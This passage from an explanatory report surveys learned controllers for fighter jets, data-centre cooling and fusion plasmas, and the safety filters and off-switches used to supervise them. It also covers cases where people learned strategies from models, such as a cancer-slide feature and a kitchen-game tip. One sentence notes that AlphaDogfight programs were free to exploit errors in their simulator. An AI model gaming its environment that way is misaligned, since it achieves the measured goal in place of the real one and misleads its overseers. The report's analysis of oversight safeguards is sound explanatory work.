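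The flights are good evidence that a learned program can fly a fighter close to another aircraft without an accident. They are weak evidence of how well it fights, because neither DARPA nor the Air Force Research Laboratory disclosed who won. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that the X-62A tests used no real-world sensors and no uncooperative opponents. The simulator's most helpful simplification was giving the program accurate information about its opponent, and how the program would perform without that information therefore remained largely untested.

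Safety pilots on board could switch the program off, and Kohler reports that they never had to during the dogfights. That is one measure of trust, but a pilot may leave a program on because he has missed a problem, so DARPA's researchers looked for other signs. Aerospace Testing International's *AI-fighter pilot to be tested this year after successful simulations* describes flights at the University of Iowa in a two-seat L-29 jet with cockpit sensors that recorded pilots' physical responses. Slides from NDIA, an American defence industry association, suggest measuring trust during a dogfight by heart rate, eye movements and how often the pilot takes over.

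*Calibrating Pilot Awareness in Autonomous Combat Aircraft* (Smith and Schnell, 2026) describes an experiment in which pilots did other combat tasks during real manoeuvres while an autonomous system appeared to fly the aircraft. Another system helped them divide their attention between those tasks and monitoring the aircraft. With it, they trusted the autonomy more, performed better and had a lower mental workload. But the autonomous system's control was simulated, so the experiment can't show whether a real one would have deserved the extra trust.

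The work has since moved to ordinary aircraft. In July 2026, DARPA (2026) announced that an AI agent was flying a standard F-16 fitted with an autonomy kit, with a pilot on board who could use a switch to change between human and AI control. The next programme will involve several aircraft fighting beyond visual range. James Valpiani, who was then managing it, said that "many hard questions remain" about how well combat AI performs and whether people can trust it. A strategy that relies on exact information should have more trouble at that range, since distant opponents are harder to track.

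### Google's data centres

Data centres need a lot of electricity to keep their servers cool. In 2016, DeepMind reported that its neural networks had cut the energy used for cooling in a live Google data centre by 40 percent. This is the company's own figure, and the cut in the centre's total electricity use would have been much smaller. DeepMind also reported the saving as a 15 percent cut in overhead, which is all the energy that doesn't go to the servers. In a centre that uses 12 units of overhead for every 100 units of computing, close to Google's average at the time, that saves 1.8 units out of 112, or about 1.6 percent of the electricity bill. That is still a large sum for a company of Google's size.

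The networks had learned from sensor records to predict how settings such as pump speeds would affect energy use. Other networks predicted temperature and pressure over the next hour, so that the system could reject settings that would take the plant outside its limits. At first the system only made recommendations. DeepMind wrote in 2018 that operators had learned new practices from it, such as spreading the cooling load across more equipment.

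It sounds wasteful to run more machines than necessary, but basic physics offers a likely explanation. The power that an ideal pump or fan needs rises with the cube of its speed $n$:

$$P \propto n^3$$

One pump at full speed uses 1 unit of power. Two pumps at half speed move about the same amount of water and use 2 × (1/2)³ = 0.25 units. Real savings are smaller because motors and pipes have other losses. Engineers have long known this rule, so running more pumps at lower speed was probably a rediscovery, but it was useful to operators who had been doing the opposite.

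Operators also said that carrying out the recommendations took too much work, and Google then let the system control the cooling directly. Every five minutes it takes readings from thousands of sensors and chooses settings that should save energy within the safety limits. It discards options whose effects it can't predict with enough confidence. The data centre's own control system then checks the settings again before applying them. Operators can switch off AI control at any time, which returns the plant to its ordinary automatic rules.

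DeepMind deliberately kept the system within a narrower range than the plant could tolerate, accepting smaller savings as a result. The company reported that savings still grew from 12 to about 30 percent over nine months. One operator was impressed that the system had learned to use winter weather to produce colder water than usual. People could understand this strategy afterwards, but had let the system act without needing to understand it first.

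DeepMind measured the 30 percent against the plant's earlier performance, so the figure may also reflect changes in the weather or the servers' workload. A later trial had a better design. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (2022), by researchers from DeepMind, Google and the building-management company Trane, reports savings of about 9 and 13 percent in live tests at two sites, though these are also the companies' own figures. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that the sites were a university campus and a building with shops, restaurants, apartments and a clinic, and that the researchers used A/B tests, which compare the learned controller with an alternative under live conditions. Such tests are easy to run at a cooling plant because engineers can switch controllers without harming anyone.

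The survey counts the two sites as evidence for reinforcement learning but leaves out Google's data centres, because it found no public primary source showing that Google's system used reinforcement learning rather than predictive control. In predictive control, a program learns a model of the plant and searches it for the best settings at each step. *Reinforcement Learning Applications* (2019) describes a predictive controller that learns a simple model from cautious random trials, then adjusts fans and water flow on server floors. The distinction matters to anyone citing the data centres as a success for reinforcement learning, but less to an operator, since the limits and the electricity meter work the same way with both methods.

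### Holding a plasma in shape

A tokamak is a ring-shaped chamber in which magnetic fields confine a plasma, a gas so hot that its atoms have split into charged particles. Researchers hope to generate electricity from nuclear fusion in the plasma. The fields have to keep the plasma off the walls, and *Reconstruction-free magnetic control of DIII-D plasma with deep reinforcement learning* (2025) notes that instabilities can grow within milliseconds. No person can react that fast, so tokamaks have always depended on automatic control. Conventional systems reconstruct the plasma's shape from magnetic measurements, then adjust the currents in the magnetic coils to correct it.

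In 2022, Jonas Degrave and colleagues, from DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center in Lausanne, reported in *Nature* that they had replaced the separate controllers of the TCV tokamak with one neural network. It received 92 measurements and set the voltages of 19 coils, 10,000 times a second. The network learned in a simulator, where its reward depended on how closely the plasma matched a shape, position and current the researchers had chosen. A second, larger network estimated future reward, but only during training, so the network that controlled the real tokamak could be small enough to run at the necessary speed.

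The researchers knew their simulator was unreliable in some conditions, so they trained the network to avoid those conditions. In AlphaDogfight, by contrast, the programs were free to exploit whatever the simulator got wrong. The network then worked on the real tokamak without further training. It produced several different plasma shapes and kept two separate plasmas in the chamber at once.

People had chosen all of these targets, and the network's achievement was to reach them with less engineering for each new shape. It may have found unfamiliar combinations of voltages, but the researchers judged it by the shape of the plasma. Its control was not precise enough at first. In 2024, Brendan Tracey and colleagues at DeepMind reported improvements that made the shape up to 65 percent more accurate in simulation, and they confirmed the benefit on TCV.

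The experiment that Jaemin Seo and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2024 comes closer to new control behaviour. They worked on DIII-D, a tokamak in San Diego, and wanted to avoid tearing instabilities, which break up the magnetic structure that confines the plasma and can end the experiment. High pressure is good for fusion but makes tearing more likely. They trained a network on records of past experiments to predict the risk of tearing. They then used its predictions to train a second network, which they rewarded more for higher pressure as long as the predicted risk stayed below a threshold, and penalised when the risk went above it.

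On the real tokamak, this controller adjusted the heating and the plasma's shape before an instability appeared. It kept the plasma stable, while a comparison run under conventional control developed a tear. Physicists already knew that both adjustments affected the risk. The timing was new, because the controller acted on a warning that no simple formula had provided. Like the insulin system RL-DITR, the controller was trained using a model learned from records. Fusion has the advantage that a test on the real machine takes seconds and a failure normally ruins only one experiment.

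Several groups have followed. The controller trained in the 2025 DIII-D work uses raw magnetic signals and skips reconstructing the plasma's shape. *Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Fusion Scenario Development* (2026) cites a 2026 demonstration of this approach on DIII-D by Subbotin, Sorokin and colleagues. It also cites work on keeping the plasma's shape through large disturbances on EAST, a Chinese tokamak. *Reinforcement learning for vertical position control on the EXL-50U spherical tokamak* (2026) applies learning to one part of the problem, controlling the plasma's height.

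Engineers can read some machine-found controllers and see how they differ from existing ones. In *Praxist* (2026), a system searched for a way to control a simulated tokamak similar to the British MAST-U. The controller it found belongs to the same family as the one on the real tokamak, but it replaces a full table of correction factors with a simple pattern of plus and minus signs and corrects seven features of the plasma instead of four. It has so far worked only in simulation.

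### Safety limits that need no explanation

Google's operators and the fusion researchers let controllers act without first requiring explanations for their decisions. They relied on operating limits, a simpler controller that could take over, and instruments that quickly showed how well the system was running. The X-62A's pilots had the first two and could see how the aircraft was flying. These safeguards work the same way whether the commands come from a neural network or a person.

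A flight experiment makes this unusually clear. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, tested a safety filter on the X-62A that can supervise a human or an AI. The filter has a backup manoeuvre, such as returning to level flight. It repeatedly predicts what would happen if the aircraft started that manoeuvre now. If $h(x)$ is the distance from a limit in state $x$, and $x_t$ is the predicted state after $t$ seconds of the backup manoeuvre, the remaining margin is roughly:

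$$m = \min_{0 \le t \le T} h(x_t)$$

The full version also requires the manoeuvre to end in a state from which the aircraft can stay safe. The filter then blends the operator's command $u$ with the backup command $u_b$:

$$u_{\text{actual}} = (1-\lambda)\,u + \lambda\,u_b$$

When the margin is large, $\lambda$ is 0 and the operator has full control. As the margin shrinks towards zero, $\lambda$ rises towards 1. Suppose the altitude limit is 1,000 feet and a pilot is diving through 3,000. A pull-out started now would bottom out at 1,800 feet, so the margin is 800 feet and the filter does nothing. If the pilot keeps diving until a pull-out would bottom out at 1,050 feet, the margin is only 50 feet and the filter has almost full control.

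The researchers flew 14 test scenarios with limits on altitude, acceleration and location. The filter enforced the limits in every scenario, even when the pilot tried to break them. It supervised only a human pilot, so these flights don't show that it can contain a learned program in the air. A program could find unusual sequences of commands that no test pilot would try. The guarantee also depends on an accurate model of the aircraft and on someone having thought of the right limits.

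In the DIII-D experiment, the limit depended on a neural network's estimate of the risk of tearing. If the network had underestimated that risk in unfamiliar conditions, the controller could have exceeded the real limit while appearing to stay within it. A limit on water temperature is safer because a thermometer can check it directly. Dharna and colleagues name fusion control as a field where a badly specified goal would be alarming, and a badly predicted limit could do similar damage. Short-term measurements can also miss gradual damage. For example, an electricity meter shows this week's savings but not whether a new way of running the pumps will wear them out years early.

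Tight limits can also keep machines from discovering some of the best strategies. Google gave up some savings by setting such limits, and keeping a fighter at a distance prevents engineers from testing whether a closer attack works. Engineers can widen the limits in steps as good results accumulate, as the X-62A team did when it moved from defensive manoeuvres to head-on ones.

A hospital could cap the doses that an insulin or sepsis policy recommends in the same way, and fall back on standard treatment. But sepsis has no measurement that shows whether a dose worked as the next glucose reading does for insulin, so even with limits, the doctor would still have to decide whether to follow the advice.

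## When people learn the strategy from the machine

A doctor who has learned a strategy no longer needs the program that found it, and she can teach the strategy to colleagues. Chess and Go players have learned from machines in this way. Someone first has to turn what the program has learned into something people can see or put into words. The best medical example so far is a pattern in slides of bowel tumours.

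### Tumour cells next to fat

After surgeons remove a bowel tumour, doctors estimate how likely the cancer is to kill the patient, partly to decide about chemotherapy. The estimate matters most in stage II, before the cancer has reached the lymph nodes, because chemotherapy helps only a small share of these patients and can harm the rest. In *Interpretable survival prediction for colorectal cancer using deep learning*, Wulczyn, Steiner and colleagues (2021) trained a neural network to make this estimate from microscope slides of stage II and III cancers. They used slides and survival records from 3,652 patients in Graz, Austria, and did not specify which features of a tumour were dangerous.

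The researchers then tested the network on 1,239 other patients. When they compared a patient who had died of the cancer within five years with one who had not, the network gave the first a higher risk score about 70 percent of the time (guessing would achieve 50). The usual clinical measures, such as the depth of the tumour and the number of affected lymph nodes, explained only 18 percent of the variation in its scores. To find out what else it relied on, the researchers took four steps:

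1. They cut the slides into squares about half a millimetre across and sampled 100,000 that contained tumour.
2. A separate network, trained to recognise similar-looking everyday photographs, turned each square into a list of numbers, so that squares that looked alike had similar lists.
3. A clustering algorithm sorted the lists into 200 groups.
4. For each patient, the researchers calculated what share of the tumour fell into each group, and tested how well these shares predicted the first network's risk score.

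The 200 shares explained 73 to 80 percent of the variation in the scores, and ten of them explained about 60 percent. The squares in one group had an average risk score of 2.76, while the next highest group averaged 0.97. These squares showed small clusters of abnormal tumour cells beside fat, a pattern the researchers called the tumour-adipose feature. The amount of this pattern alone predicted five-year outcomes almost as well as the whole network did. It put 66 percent of pairs in the right order, compared with 70 percent for the network, and in a more recent set of patients the figures were 68 and 69 percent.

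The same method can expose artefacts. One of the ten groups consisted of out-of-focus squares, which the network rated as low risk. Most of them showed less aggressive tumour, which may explain the rating. But a network that rated squares as low risk because they were blurred would be dangerous, and the problem would not be visible from a risk score alone.

Five people then studied 50 examples of the feature, practised on 50 more squares, and tried to pick it out in another 200. They agreed with the computer's grouping on 87.0 to 95.5 percent of the squares. All five were members of the research team. The test measured how well they could recognise the pattern and did not check whether their judgement would predict anything about a patient.

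### Two pathologists with a microscope

L'Imperio, Wulczyn and colleagues tested that in *Pathologist Validation of a Machine Learning–Derived Feature for Colon Cancer Risk Stratification* (2023). Two pathologists examined slides from 258 patients at a hospital in Monza, Italy, using ordinary microscopes and without knowing the patients' outcomes. They recorded whether the feature was absent, present in one place, present in several places, or widespread.

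They chose the same one of these four scores in 72 percent of cases, and agreed in 90 percent on whether the feature was widespread. Some of that agreement would occur by chance, because most tumours do not have the feature widely. The kappa statistic corrects for this, with $p_o$ for the observed agreement and $p_e$ for the agreement expected by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

The study reports a kappa of 0.69. With 90 percent observed agreement, this implies that chance alone would have produced about 68 percent agreement, since (0.90 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) is about 0.69. A kappa of 0.69 is good for a new sign. For tumour cells in blood and lymph vessels, a sign pathologists already look for, earlier studies found kappas of only 0.23 to 0.28 on standard slides.

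Within six years, 40 of the 63 patients with the widespread feature had died (63 percent), compared with 71 of the other 195 (36 percent). After adjustment for cancer stage, patients with the widespread feature died at 1.87 times the rate of the others (95 percent confidence interval 1.23 to 2.85). For deaths from the cancer itself, the ratio was 2.29, but only 36 such deaths were recorded, so the interval was wide (1.09 to 4.70).

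The main analysis was less clear. The researchers had decided in advance to count the feature as present if it appeared in several places or was widespread. By that definition it predicted death from any cause, with a ratio of 1.55, but not death from the cancer to a statistically significant degree. Patients with the feature in one or several places died at about the same rate as those without it. L'Imperio and colleagues describe the risk as depending on how much of the feature is present, but these numbers look more like a threshold, which a study at another hospital could check. Google, which developed the original network, partly funded this study and helped design it.

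The feature is not yet a strategy because it does not tell a doctor what to do. A patient with a poor outlook may or may not benefit from chemotherapy. To find out, researchers would have to randomly assign stage II patients with the feature to chemotherapy or observation.

### A sign that people found in the same year

Pathologists had described a very similar sign, which they called SARIFA, without using the network. *The SARIFA biomarker in the context of basic research of lipid-driven cancers* notes that it appeared in the same year as the tumour-adipose feature. A bowel tumour has the sign if at least five tumour cells directly touch fat cells, with no scar-like tissue or inflammation in between.

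Reitsam, Grosser and colleagues (2024) compared the machine's feature with the pathologists' definition in *Converging deep learning and human-observed tumor-adipocyte interaction as a biomarker*. Of 175 published squares with the machine's feature, 117 (67 percent) also met the pathologists' definition, including the 25 most typical. None of the 125 squares without the feature did. The machine's feature therefore seems to cover the sign pathologists identified, plus cases where tumour cells are close to fat but not touching it.

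That fringe may be useless. Among 138 tumours without direct contact, about a third still had the machine's feature, and those patients did not do significantly worse than the others. About 45 patients are too few to rule out a moderate effect, but the result suggests that direct contact is what matters and that the pathologists defined the feature better than the clustering algorithm did.

The tie makes it hard to call the feature either a rediscovery or a new find. It also makes an artefact less likely, because people looking at tissue and a network trained on survival found nearly the same sign independently. *Predicting lymph node metastasis from primary tumor histology and clinicopathologic factors* describes another network that relied on a related pattern of inflamed fat to predict whether cancer had spread to the lymph nodes. *Direct tumour–adipocyte contact / Stroma AReactive Invasion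 Front Area (TAC/SARIFA)*, a meta-analysis of the sign people found, reports that trained pathologists can look for it on routine slides without extra stains, but that every study so far has been retrospective.

### Putting a name to what a model sees

Pathologists already had words for tumour cells and fat, but models often respond to features that nobody has named. *Machine Learning as a Tool for Hypothesis Generation* (Ludwig and Mullainathan, 2024) introduces a procedure for naming such features and applies it to American judges' decisions about whether to jail defendants before trial. By law, these decisions should depend on the risk the defendant poses.

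A model that received only the defendant's mug shot explained between a quarter and nearly half of the predictable variation in judges' detention decisions. Detention rates differed by 20.4 percentage points between the quarter of defendants with the highest predicted chance of detention and the quarter with the lowest, compared with only 4.8 points between people arrested for violent and non-violent crimes. Because the model predicted judges' decisions rather than defendants' behavior, the result does not mean that a person's face shows whether they are a criminal.

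The model stayed almost as predictive after the researchers controlled for the obvious explanations of race, age and sex, as well as for skin colour and four impressions that psychologists had already studied, such as trustworthiness. It also stayed highly predictive after they controlled for the guesses of people they paid to predict the judges' decisions.

To find out which facial features affected the model's predictions, the researchers used software to alter mug shots so that the predicted chance of detention was as high or as low as possible, while the rest of the face changed as little as possible. The resulting pairs differed mainly in the features that affected the prediction, unlike pairs of real faces, which also differ in many irrelevant ways. Volunteers looked at these pairs, guessed which face had the higher predicted chance of detention, and learned after each guess whether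 they were right. Their accuracy rose from a little over half to nearly 70 percent.

The volunteers then described the difference in their own words, and many said it was how well-groomed the person looked. Other people rated real mug shots for grooming, and their ratings matched both the model's predictions and the judges' decisions. The researchers repeated the procedure with pairs that were equally well-groomed, and volunteers named a second feature, a heavy or wide face. Using volunteers was sensible because the researchers could have read their own ideas into the pictures if they had named the features themselves.

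Judges were more lenient to people who were well-groomed or had heavier faces. Detention rates differed by 5.5 percentage points between the best- and worst-groomed quarters, and by 7 points between the heaviest and thinnest faces. Staff at a public defender's office and a legal aid society had not known about either pattern. In an experiment, members of the public who played the judge were also more likely to detain people when the software had randomly altered their pictures to look less well-groomed or thinner. This suggests that appearance can affect such decisions, but Ludwig and Mullainathan do not claim to have shown that it does in court.

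This model appears to have learned a bad habit that judges did not know they had, which nobody would want to copy, but the same procedure could be used to learn better strategies. Its inventors suggest applying it to other kinds of data, including company filings and rapid price movements. It may work less well there, because people are unusually good at noticing small changes in a face but not in a price series.

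### A strategy that outlasted its inventors

Naming a strategy does not guarantee that people will adopt or remember it. Brinkmann and colleagues studied this with their network puzzle, in which links that lose points lead to the highest rewards. A player who always avoids losses can earn at most 2,000 points (10 × 200). One who accepts three losses of 50 at the start can then collect 400 seven times, for a total of 2,650. Any score above 2,000 therefore shows that the player has found the better strategy.

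The experiment had 1,155 participants in 30 populations, each with five generations of eight players. In 15 populations, all the players were human. In the other 15, Q-learning programs took three of the eight places in the first generation. From the second generation on, each person saw the average scores of five players from the previous generation, chose one to learn from, and watched and repeated that player's moves. People knew that some of these players might be machines, but not which ones.

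Of the 600 people in the human-only populations, one discovered the strategy, and four others learned it from that person. In the mixed populations, 90 percent of the first learners chose a machine as their teacher, and at least one person in each population learned the strategy. Nine of the 15 mixed populations kept it in every later generation, although the machines had played only in the first. In each generation, about 30 to 50 percent of people in the mixed populations could explain in writing that they had accepted losses on purpose, so many of them were not just copying moves.

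In the generation that learned directly from machines, people in the mixed populations scored about 405 points more than people in the other populations. Three generations later, the advantage had fallen to 229 points, and six populations had lost the strategy.

Brinkmann and colleagues conclude that a machine's discovery can last among people if it meets three conditions:

- **It is hard to discover.** In pilot experiments, people found simple strategies without help, so the machines had nothing to add.
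- **People can learn it.** Other pilots used strategies that required a long and exact series of moves, and participants could not learn them or pass them on.
- **It is visibly better.** In a computer simulation of the experiment, the machines' benefit disappeared when learners copied a random player instead of the one with the best score.

After the pilots, the researchers adjusted the puzzle until it met all three conditions. The experiment is therefore good evidence that people can keep a machine's strategy in favourable cases, but it can't show how often real problems meet the same conditions.

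### One tip for a busy kitchen

A policy that is too complicated for people to learn may still contain one useful piece of advice. Bastani, Bastani and Sinchaisri (2025), in *Improving Human Sequential Decision Making with Reinforcement Learning*, looked for such advice in a computer game about running a kitchen. The player assigns jobs to a chef, a sous-chef and a server to get four burgers chopped, cooked and plated as quickly as possible. The chef cooks fast but plates slowly, while the server cooks slowly but plates fast. Leaving a worker idle is sometimes better than giving them a job they are bad at, which players find hard to accept. With perfect play, the order takes 20 time steps.

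The researchers first recorded how people played without help and calculated the best policy, including the value $Q^*(s,a)$ of every action in every situation. They then searched through rules of the form "if this is the situation, do that" for the one that would have helped those players most:

$$\hat\rho = \arg\max_{\rho}\; \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\sum_{t} Q^*\big(s_{i,t},\, \rho(s_{i,t}, a_{i,t})\big)$$

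Here $k$ is the number of recorded games, and $s_{i,t}$ and $a_{i,t}$ are the situation and the player's action at step $t$ of game $i$. The tip $\rho$ replaces the player's action when its condition applies and otherwise leaves it unchanged.

An invented example shows why this differs from listing people's most common mistakes. Suppose players give a plating job to the chef in 60 of 100 games and lose three steps each time. A tip against this would save an average of 1.8 steps per game. They make another mistake in 90 of the 100 games but lose only half a step each time, so a tip against that one would save 0.45 steps per game. The formula selects the tip about the chef, even though the other mistake is more common.

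The program's tip for the fully staffed kitchen was "chef should never plate". In the main experiment, 2,328 people recruited online played either with a full kitchen or in a version where the chef left partway through. They received the program's tip, the tip earlier players had suggested most often, a tip based on the most frequent difference from perfect play, or no tip. Bastani and colleagues report that people given the program's tip did better than the other three groups. With practice, they also improved in ways the tip did not cover, apparently because it helped them understand the rest of the problem.

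One weakness of the method is that $Q^*$ measures how good an action is if the player makes no mistakes afterwards, so a tip could look valuable but hurt a player who doesn't know what to do next. This did not spoil the results in the kitchen, where nothing was random and players could practise the whole task several times.

Bastani and colleagues hope to apply the idea to real work. They cite earlier research in which experienced doctors had learned to order laboratory tests as early as possible, which shortened patients' visits. That rule takes one sentence to explain but is slow to learn alone, because many other things affect the length of a visit.

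### What is missing in medicine and finance

In medicine, the condition that most often fails is visible success. In the simulation by Brinkmann and colleagues, the best strategy averaged 2,200 points and the ordinary one 1,400, with random variation of only about 14 points, so copying the top scorer could not mislead anyone. Suppose instead that five doctors have each treated 50 similar patients, and one of them uses a strategy that cuts the death rate from 40 to 35 percent. That doctor will have the lowest death rate of the five only about 40 percent of the time, so a colleague who copies the most successful doctor will usually copy the wrong one. If the best doctor also gets the sickest patients, the comparison is even less reliable.

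Investors also have difficulty telling skill from luck. If one of five funds has a true Sharpe ratio of 0.5 and the others have no skill, the good fund will have the best five-year record about 53 percent of the time. Real investors choose from thousands of funds, so the best records are mostly luck. Funds also have good reason not to teach what they learn, since a profitable signal loses value as more people trade on it.

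The results of insulin dosing are visible within hours, but trials have produced no strategy that specialists would find hard to discover. Google's cooling plants came closest to meeting all three conditions. Operators had not been spreading the load over more machines, the rule to do so is easy to state, and the electricity meter shows whether it works.

Sepsis treatment is also hard to reduce to a simple rule. Doctors could easily remember that the AI Clinician generally recommended less fluid and more vasopressor, but that advice was not new, and nobody could memorise its separate recommendations for 750 patient states. The vasopressin rule is similarly hard to simplify, since starting the drug early in everyone showed no benefit.

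Compression can be informative even when it produces nothing new. Nagel's one-line formula, for example, showed that the forecasting model with 12,000 features was mostly following momentum.

A tip is also only as good as the action values used to choose it. These values are exact in the kitchen game, but in sepsis they are estimated from the records of patients who differ in ways the records don't show. A search for the most valuable tip would therefore tend to select an action whose value is overestimated, and a short, memorable sentence would spread that error faster than an opaque program could. But a hospital can test a short rule in an ordinary trial, without software, as researchers are already doing with a fixed threshold for starting vasopressin.

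Formal studies can also show doctors that a strategy works when they can't see the results themselves. No pathologist could have noticed from her own cases that widespread contact between tumour and fat nearly doubles the death rate, because the deaths come years after she has looked at the slide. The two pathologists in Monza learned to see the pattern from a set of pictures, but showing that it was worth looking for took records of 258 patients, covering up to eight years.
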